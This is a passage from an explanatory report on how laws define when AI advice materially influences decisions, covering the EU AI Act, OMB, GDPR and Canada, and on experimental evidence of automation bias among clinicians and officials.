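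What the standard covers depends largely on the word "a" in "a principal basis". The legal publication Just Security, discussing an earlier version with the same phrase, argues that a principal basis need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one. This reading seems more natural, since a decision can have several principal bases but only one predominant reason. On this reading, the ranking is a principal basis for choosing whom to investigate. An agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards could answer that the decision affecting people's rights is the later one to refuse payment, for which the official relies on her own investigation.

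### Material influence under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act starts from a list of uses. Annex III names eight broad areas, among them employment, law enforcement and essential public services, and lists particular uses within each that make a system "high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. (AI in medical devices can become high-risk by another route, through product-safety law.)

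Article 6(3) then lets a provider exempt a system on the list if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets this to mean that the provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, with no separate assessment of how much harm it could do.

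- (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned documents into text or finding duplicates. It fails this condition if it scores documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful".
- (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity. A writing assistant can polish a manager's finished promotion report, but software that proposes a substantially different result doesn't qualify.
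- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when software finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. The teacher must have finished grading first, and the software must not replace or influence the grades without proper human review.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a type of claim.

Conditions (b) and (c) both require a person to finish the work before the software comments on it. This protects the person's independent view, as when a radiologist reads the films before seeing the computer's marks. Most advisory tools can't meet these conditions because they advise the user while she is still deciding.

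Makers of advisory tools are most tempted to rely on condition (d), since almost any advice could be called preparation for a decision. The European Commission therefore interprets it narrowly. The output may be a general input to the official's assessment, but the Commission considers that a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case plays a decisive role and so is not preparatory. By this standard, most of the advisory tools that assurance deals with fail the condition by definition.

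A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The benefits ranking profiles claimants because it uses their personal data to predict whether they are dishonest, but a customs tool that rates a shipment's risk from its contents and route does not profile anyone.

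#### Why adding a person doesn't change the classification

The draft guidelines reject the argument that a system should be exempt because a person retains discretion over the decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission says human involvement cannot change. High-risk systems are already required to have human oversight, so it would be odd if a provider could escape the classification by promising oversight.

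One of the Commission's examples is almost identical to the invented tool. A system checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for investigation, and a human case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission treats this system as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, so it counts the effect of being investigated as well as the official's final decision. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies to credit scoring and wouldn't help the benefits office.

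Providers can't avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system up. If one module collects data, another scores it and a third sorts the scores, the European Commission assesses them together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough either if the provider's marketing promotes those uses, as the Commission explains in the chapter on general principles.

The provider may still use human involvement to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, and here the draft is less strict. It exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that the handler must review the relevant information before deciding. But a summary can influence a decision as much as a recommendation can. If it leaves out the paragraph explaining why a claimant can't climb stairs, a handler with forty files may never read that paragraph.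 The exemption repeats the discretion argument, because it depends on the handler going back to the original report.

Two chatbot examples have a similar weakness. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk, while one that supplies facts such as the claimant's age is exempt. This distinction is sensible as long as the facts are right, but a wrong date of birth could decide a claim for an old-age benefit just as surely as wrong legal advice could.

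The Commission looks more closely at the user's freedom to ignore a tool's advice in an employment example. A delivery app that suggests areas where demand will be high falls outside the high-risk category because couriers can ignore the suggestions without penalty, the company keeps no record of who declined them, and declining doesn't reduce a courier's access to later work. The same questions would be worth asking about an official who is formally free to depart from a ranking but knows that her manager will ask about every departure.

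#### Who decides, and from when

The provider makes the first assessment of whether a condition applies and doesn't need permission to claim the exemption. It must document its reasoning and register the exempted system in an EU database before putting it on the market. The maker of an exempt medical tool in America doesn't have to leave a record that authorities can find. National market surveillance authorities in the EU can evaluate the classification afterwards and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

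The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Even the final version won't bind the courts, though national authorities will probably use it as their starting point.

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. For systems already in use by the new date, the rules apply only if their design changes significantly, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Public authorities instead have a final deadline, which the Commission's draft sets at 2 August 2030. A benefits office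 that installed its ranking in 2026 could therefore run it for nearly four years before these duties took effect.

### Canada's test of assistance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has been binding on most federal departments since 2020, defines an automated decision system as technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. A tool used in administrative decisions about clients is therefore not exempt just because an official makes the final decision.

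The department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels based on its likely effects on people's rights, health, economic interests and the environment. The duties increase with the level, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. Canada uses human involvement as a safeguard for systems that its rules already cover.

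A very wide definition avoids most arguments about how much a tool influenced a decision, but it can cover trivial tools as well as dangerous ones, and the department then has to fill in forms for both. The four levels reduce this paperwork but don't eliminate it.

### One tool under seven tests

The table shows how each test applies to the benefits ranking if the relevant law governs the office and the official reads each claim before choosing whom to investigate.

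| Test | Does it cover the ranking? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, "solely automated" | Probably not | The official can depart from the ranking. The answer changes if she investigates the top 20 without looking at them. |
| SCHUFA, "draws strongly" | Possibly | The 18 out of 20 suggests strong reliance, but a six-week delay must count as a significant effect. |
| UK, no "meaningful human involvement" | Probably not | Reading the claims is probably meaningful, although the heavy use of profiling counts against that. |
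| New York City Local Law 144 | No | The law covers only hiring and promotion. A similar ranking of job applicants would be covered if it outweighed every other criterion. |
| US federal agencies, "a principal basis" | Disputed | The answer is yes for the choice of whom to investigate, and probably no for the decision to refuse payment. |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Yes | The tool profiles claimants, and the Commission's draft gives a nearly identical example. |
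| Canada, "assists or replaces" | Yes | The tool assists an official's judgement about a claimant. |

Several of these answers depend on how far the ranking changes the official's choices. The figure of 18 out of 20 doesn't show this, because she might have picked many of the same claims unaided. The office could find out by asking equally experienced officials to choose from the same 400 claims with the ranking hidden. If they picked 6 of the software's top 20, the ranking would account for about 12 of the 18. None of the laws in the table requires the office to run this comparison before it classifies the tool. In practice, officials and lawyers estimate the software's influence from a description of the workflow.

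### How organisations apply the thresholds

The US Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of its AI systems under the OMB memorandum. The memorandum presumes that certain kinds of use are high-impact, but agency officials can decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition. According to the trade publication FedScoop, the department classed 51 of its active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It presumed another 46 were high-impact but then decided they weren't. Many of the 46 belong to the two agencies that police the border and carry out deportations. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), those two agencies reported 78 law-enforcement uses between them for 2025. The whole department classed only 35 law-enforcement uses as high-impact.

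The best-documented dispute concerns surveillance towers on the border. Their software picks out people, vehicles and animals in camera images and alerts border agents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) treats the towers as not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item", as quoted in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

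She is right about where the agents go, because an agent who drives to a particular ravine after an alert has hardly any other basis for going there. The department has a better case on arrests, since the agent can see for himself who is there when he arrives. A simple motion sensor would also have sent him to the ravine, and few people would call the sensor a principal basis for an arrest. The answer therefore depends largely on whether an encounter with agents is itself a significant effect on someone's rights, which Froude thinks it can be.

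Froude also argues more broadly that people can't unsee an AI's output, so it necessarily becomes part of the basis for what they do next. But the same is true of a weather report or a colleague's remark, so every piece of information would pass a threshold set this way. An output can also be part of the basis for a decision without being a principal basis for it.

Just Security found that in an earlier inventory the department seemed to treat human review as enough to keep a tool out of the strictest category, even where the tool was part of a process likely to affect people's rights. Neither OMB nor the department had publicly explained what "a principal basis" meant. The inventory also doesn't show whether a reviewer rejects one alert in three or one in three thousand, although those rates imply very different levels of protection.

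The classification also affects how much evidence outsiders see. Once an agency moves a use out of the high-impact category, OMB no longer requires it to meet the same standards as the uses that remain. FedScoop quotes a critic, Bowman, who said that "the file gets thinner" as soon as the department lowers its view of a system's risk. The department did explain why it downgraded a database of visa applicants, describing the tool as an advanced search function whose outputs weren't a principal basis for any decision. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without the missing paperwork.

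In New York City, employers judge for themselves whether their hiring software outweighs the other criteria in a decision, and they don't have to publish that judgement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer that posted nothing may have broken the law, but it may also have no such software, or have decided that its software doesn't outweigh the other criteria, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

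An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 also found weak enforcement. The city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since a rejected applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that software ranked her.

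### Bank models that only inform decisions

American bank regulators have long taken a different approach to models. Their main guidance was SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition applies whether the estimate triggers a loan automatically or goes to a loan officer who can ignore it. If a bank used a statistical ranking like the benefits tool to pick out suspicious loan applications, the ranking would be a model whoever made the final decision.

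Influence matters at the next step, when the bank decides how much scrutiny the model needs. The regulators use "exposure" to mean how significant a model's output is to the bank's decisions. Exposure and purpose together determine how material the model is. For an immaterial model, the bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material. A material model warrants rigorous oversight, including "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to criticise it and senior enough to get it changed. Validation generally comes before first use. Because materiality depends partly on exposure, a tool that starts as a minor input should attract more scrutiny as it becomes decisive, whereas a tool that falls below a legal threshold at the outset may never be examined again.

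The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences, so its guidance mainly covers losses to the bank and gives much less coverage to the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan. Validation compares the model's outputs with later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. This tests the model's standalone performance but not the loan officers' assisted performance. The regulators do warn that an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it.

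The 2026 revision also narrowed the guidance. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes that the definition of a model no longer mentions mathematical theories. The new text excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank solely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

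Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope too, because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. A regression that estimates the chance of default therefore counts as a model, but a language model that writes a two-page summary of the same application for the same loan officer does not, even if she relies on the summary more. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should guide the controls on such tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

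## How advice changes the judgement of the person who receives it

The benefits office could measure its ranking's influence by hiding the ranking from some officials and comparing their choices with those of officials who see it. Psychologists and medical researchers have run many similar experiments, in which they give people cases with and without advice, or with right and wrong advice, and compare the decisions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found only two set in real clinical environments. In twelve of the 45, the researchers controlled the advice themselves instead of using a working AI. Experiments like these can establish that advice changes decisions, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so on a busy ward.

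On the hypothetical surgical ward, the red names on the screen influence which patients the doctor sees first. If the screen also showed the lower scores, a score of 48 would give her a starting point before she met the patient. Checking the score would take time she doesn't have. A score that matched her own impression would make her more confident in that impression, and she would probably accept a reassuring score more readily if she already thought the patient looked well. Most experiments record only the final decision, so the evidence for some of these effects is much better than for others.

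### Where the user looks

The clearest evidence about attention comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues compared professional readers who saw the software's marks with others who read the same films without them. On cancer cases where the software had placed no mark at all, the unaided readers made the right decision 46% of the time and the aided readers 21%. The aided readers had all the information the unaided readers had, but they may have searched the unmarked areas less carefully, or noticed something and dismissed it because it wasn't marked. The two groups were different people and the cases were unusually hard, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to ordinary screening.

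In a later experiment, which Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI help while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Their gaze patterns changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong, which suggests that the prompts affected how the readers searched as well as what they concluded. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

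*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, also found that software marks affected how long radiologists took to reach an abnormality, how long they looked at it and how much of the lungs they viewed. Such changes needn't be harmful. A mark that leads a radiologist straight to a tumour saves her time, and is a problem only if she then stops searching the rest of the image.

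Software that directs doctors' attention can help patients when it is right. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, also reviewed by Sánchez, software marked possible growths on the live video. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Because the trial took place in real clinics, it is stronger evidence than either mammography experiment, but it didn't measure how many patients later developed cancer.

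### The estimate the user starts from

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to guess too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65 in front of each participant, then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among people who saw the 65.

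A risk score, unlike a wheel of fortune, contains real information, so a sensible doctor should adjust their judgement towards it. To find out whether people adjust too far, researchers need cases in which the advice is wrong and the user has the means to notice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how advice affects radiologists' judgement of mammograms. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 examinations on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each examination came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

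| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The higher figures come from examinations with correct suggestions, so the gap also includes the benefit of good advice, and the experiment had no unaided readings to separate the two effects. Adjacent ratings on the scale can also be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion can easily change which one a radiologist chooses.

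*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The trainees chose the right next step in 126 of 150 readings (84.0%) when the estimate was right, and in 101 of 150 (67.3%) when it was deliberately wrong. The drop in correct BI-RADS ratings, from 72.7% to 62.0%, was smaller and could have been due to chance. Trainees early in their residency accounted for most of the decline, while advanced trainees did about as well with wrong estimates as with right ones.

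Experience gave even more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were false alarms on harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers gave the scans with false alarms the lowest rating for suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. There were only three readers at each level of experience, so one expert who was unusually reluctant to follow the marks could have affected the result considerably.

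Researchers can measure the pull of advice directly if users give an estimate, see the advice and then give a second estimate. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and moves to 40%, her weight of advice is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used this measure with 223 dermatologists and found an average of about 0.1.

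### What checking costs

A ward doctor can accept a score immediately, but to check it she has to go to the bedside and count breaths. Suppose a check takes four minutes and the score is misleading for one patient in 50. Checking all 30 of her patients would take two hours and reveal an average of 0.6 misleading scores. She has other work that would help patients more, so it may be reasonable for her to skip most of the checks, in which case the hospital shouldn't count on her to make them.

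Skipping checks in this way would fit Mosier and colleagues' view that people use automated cues instead of looking for information, though few of the experiments measure effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because its advice on images is easier to check. When software draws a box on a colonoscopy video, a doctor can check it by looking at the spot inside. But to check a proposed diagnosis for a patient with six symptoms, she has to do much of the reasoning that the software was supposed to save her. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so Sánchez presents it as a hypothesis.

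The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from an electrical trace of the heart. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patients went on to receive drugs they didn't need. The clinicians had the trace, and checking it is quick compared with most medical checks.

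*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and had time to check them against their normal reference sources. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

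Blinded assessors scored each doctor's reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group that received unmodified recommendations and 73.3% in the group that received some flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

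These averages understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on each of those. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. As Sánchez points out, it also had no untrained doctors, and the course may have reduced the loss without eliminating it.

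Software makers often add explanations to make the AI's advice easier to check. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, got worse in two, and showed no effect in six. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to go along with the AI when it was wrong. A doctor can read an explanation much faster than she can examine the patient, and afterwards she may feel that she has checked the advice.

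### Confidence after agreement

Two opinions that agree are better evidence than one, provided that people formed them separately. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and a tool does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 97%.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time. A doctor who looks at its answer first and simply adopts it will always agree with the tool, but will be right only 90% of the time. To the doctor, this can feel much like reaching the same answer independently. A doctor who doesn't realise how much the tool influenced her will be surer of the answer than she should be, and so will a colleague who reads in her notes that she and the tool agreed.

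There is little direct evidence about confidence. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that highlights possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. The analysis covered 21 clinicians, who each judged two cases with the software and two without. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were somewhat more confident with the software, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence was high whether or not the software was right.

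The same study found that trainees never reached the right diagnosis when the software was wrong, but the published percentages imply that this result rests on only four decisions. Clinicians who had finished their training were right in four of six such decisions.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners judging skin lesions, found that advice the doctors attributed to an AI made them more confident in straightforward cases, but not when the case was uncertain or the advice was wrong. The doctors apparently retained some sense of when to be reassured. Jackson and colleagues also found two studies in which wrong advice lowered clinicians' confidence in their decisions, and one in which it didn't.

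People don't always reject advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short cases each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each answer, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points based on their answer. They trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), and they rejected 112 of the 680 right ones. The real acceptance rates may be slightly higher, because 50 missing answers were counted as rejections.

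Participants in this study could accept or reject a recommendation but could not ask for another test or a colleague's opinion, which many nurses would do if they only half believed it. However, plenty of real software offers the same two options. If a hospital surveys its staff and finds healthy scepticism about a tool, that does not establish that they reject its errors.

### Advice that fits what the user already thinks

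Jackson and colleagues cite studies of AI in real use in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so the software made no difference to patients. The clinicians may have been stubborn, or they may have had information that the software lacked. Either way, advice that people take only when they already agree with it can't correct their mistakes.

Selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, is more troubling. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, two public-administration researchers, tested for it in the Netherlands in experiments published in 2023. The first, with 605 participants, compared responses to identical predictions attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, found the same, but also found that people were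 more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a group. This tendency did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is possible, but civil servants may instead be less prone to the effect than the general public. With one positive and one negative result, it is reasonable to test for selective adherence in an office but not to assume it.

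If it does occur, testing the tool alone won't reveal it. Suppose the benefits ranking wrongly places ten honest claimants from each of two ethnic groups near the top of the list. The official investigates nine from one group and five from the other, because the first nine look to her like people who cheat. An auditor who examined only the ranking would find that its errors fell equally on both groups.

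Users can also have good reasons to follow some kinds of advice more readily than others. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if an AI classified it as malignant. When they thought a lesion malignant and the AI classified it as benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. This difference is sensible because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. Doctors may behave differently in a clinic, but if they act as they said, such a tool would tend to add biopsies and rarely prevent any.

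The source of the advice seems to matter less than the term "automation bias" suggests. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced doctors' accuracy about equally. But Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person.

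### Specialists who mostly kept their own answers

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study had the opposite problem from the radiologists in the mammography experiment. Each classified 24 pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw the AI's opinion and could then change the answer. The experimenters had told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 pictures. The table, calculated from the study's published counts, covers all 5,352 decisions.

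| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists resisted most of the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. The study counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, which lowers the dermatologists' scores somewhat. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. If they mean the dermatologist study, its counts don't support the claim.

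On average, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, so they weren't ignoring it. But when they disagreed with the AI, they gave up right answers 14.4% of the time and wrong answers 10.0% of the time. They still gained overall because they had far more wrong answers that the AI could correct than right answers that it could lead them to abandon.

Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its corrections but also more likely to follow its errors, while those with more experience tended to rely on it less in both situations. Training that only raised or lowered trust would therefore reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. To rely on the system appropriately, people need the separate skill of telling right advice from wrong.

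We can't be sure why the dermatologists resisted the advice when so many radiologists followed it. The dermatologists had to record an answer before they saw the advice, and people are often reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. They also received no feedback during the task, so they could not discover that the AI was outperforming them. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions. The two studies also used different images, scales and measures of success, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

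In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tried a sequence similar to the dermatologists' with 94 radiographers (who take X-rays), 54 of them students. The study examined decision switching, which is when someone changes an initial answer after receiving new information or looking again. Each participant judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then the AI's verdict with a percentage confidence. Participants could change their answer after each kind of feedback.

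The AI had performed well on its test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback still improved participants' accuracy, except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. The exception for students is worrying because the purpose of reading the X-rays is to find abnormalities. Some of the improvement may have come from participants looking at the image again each time they received feedback. Their reported trust in the AI fell during the study, which was fair given how often it was wrong.

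Across the wider literature, expertise has mixed effects. Jackson and colleagues found five studies in which experts agreed with AI less often than non-experts, and five with no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The effect of these tendencies on total errors depends on how often the tool is wrong and in which cases.

### Pressure from the organisation

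Employees usually have to explain to a manager why they disagreed with the advice, but participants in these experiments did not. Employers can also make disagreement harder without forbidding it.

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend cases to officials for action, including enforcement. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained the tool's training manuals through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. According to the manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation has to tick boxes and write an explanation, while one who accepts it has to press a button and confirm that the case records are up to date.

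Privacy International argues that this arrangement encourages officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. The Home Office says the tool helps it prioritise work and that an official reviews every recommendation. The manuals support Privacy International's description of the screens, but they don't show that officials accept bad recommendations. Showing that would require comparing their decisions with those of officials who can't see the tool's output, as in the benefits office.

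It is reasonable to ask officials to explain a rejection, because they might be ignoring the tool out of laziness or prejudice, and because explanations can help developers find its faults. But as in the simulated psychologists' workplace, only disagreement takes extra effort, so an official who is 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong may let it stand to avoid the paperwork. The department also has no record of why officials accepted the recommendations they didn't reject. Sánchez, drawing on an article by the medical ethicist Sokol, recommends that clinicians record their justification for either choice.

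Workload has a similar effect. The ward doctor can't spare two hours for checking because she was assigned thirty patients. If the hospital bought the score partly so that each doctor could look after more patients, the extra patients take up the time she might have spent questioning it. The experiments offer little help in estimating how much this matters. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no fixed limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the results don't isolate the effect of the time limit.

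An employer can go further and set a target for agreement, which is one of the allegations in a lawsuit over nH Predict, software from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. The software compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The estates of two patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used its estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care that elderly patients were entitled to under Medicare Advantage, privately run insurance plans within the public Medicare programme.

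The complaint alleges that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. If so, the employees had almost no discretion, because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target instead applied to an employee's average across all her patients, she could allow one patient a longer stay only by shortening another's.

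UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. At that stage a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge did not find that the alleged target existed or that the software had replaced anyone's judgement.

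The complaint's most quoted figure, an alleged error rate of more than 90% for the software, also needs care. It is based on the claim that patients who appealed against a denial won more than nine times in ten. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, this would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But many patients may also have had good grounds for an appeal and been too ill to pursue one.

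An employer's target for agreement also makes the agreement rate useless as evidence about the tool. If employees lose their jobs for departing from its estimates, they will almost always agree with them, whether or not the tool is any good. The length of stay may even appear to confirm the prediction, because a patient whose insurer stops paying on day 17 is likely to go home that day.

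## How many of a tool's errors the user's discretion catches

The discretion argument is partly a claim about numbers, because "a competent user will catch the errors" could mean nine in ten of them or one in ten. For a yes-or-no decision, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

final error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × o,

where e is the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, a is the chance that the user follows wrong advice, and o is the chance that the user wrongly overrides right advice. The discretion argument is about a. But the same freedom also lets a user throw away good advice, which is what o measures.

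### A thousand cases

If a tool gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, its error rate e is 10%. If its users override right advice 2% of the time, the 900 cases with right advice produce 18 wrong decisions. If they follow wrong advice 15% of the time, the other 100 cases add 15 wrong decisions, for a total of 33. If they follow it 60% of the time, the total is 78. A study of the tool's standalone performance would give the same result in both situations.

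If these users would get 150 cases wrong without the tool, they are better off with it, even if they follow 60% of its wrong advice. That could change if the tool were wrong more often. The table varies only how often the tool is wrong, keeping a at 60% and o at 2%.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors per 1,000 by the tool alone | Errors by the user with the tool | Errors by the user alone |
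|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 26 | 150 |
| 10% | 100 | 78 | 150 |
| 30% | 300 | 194 | 150 |

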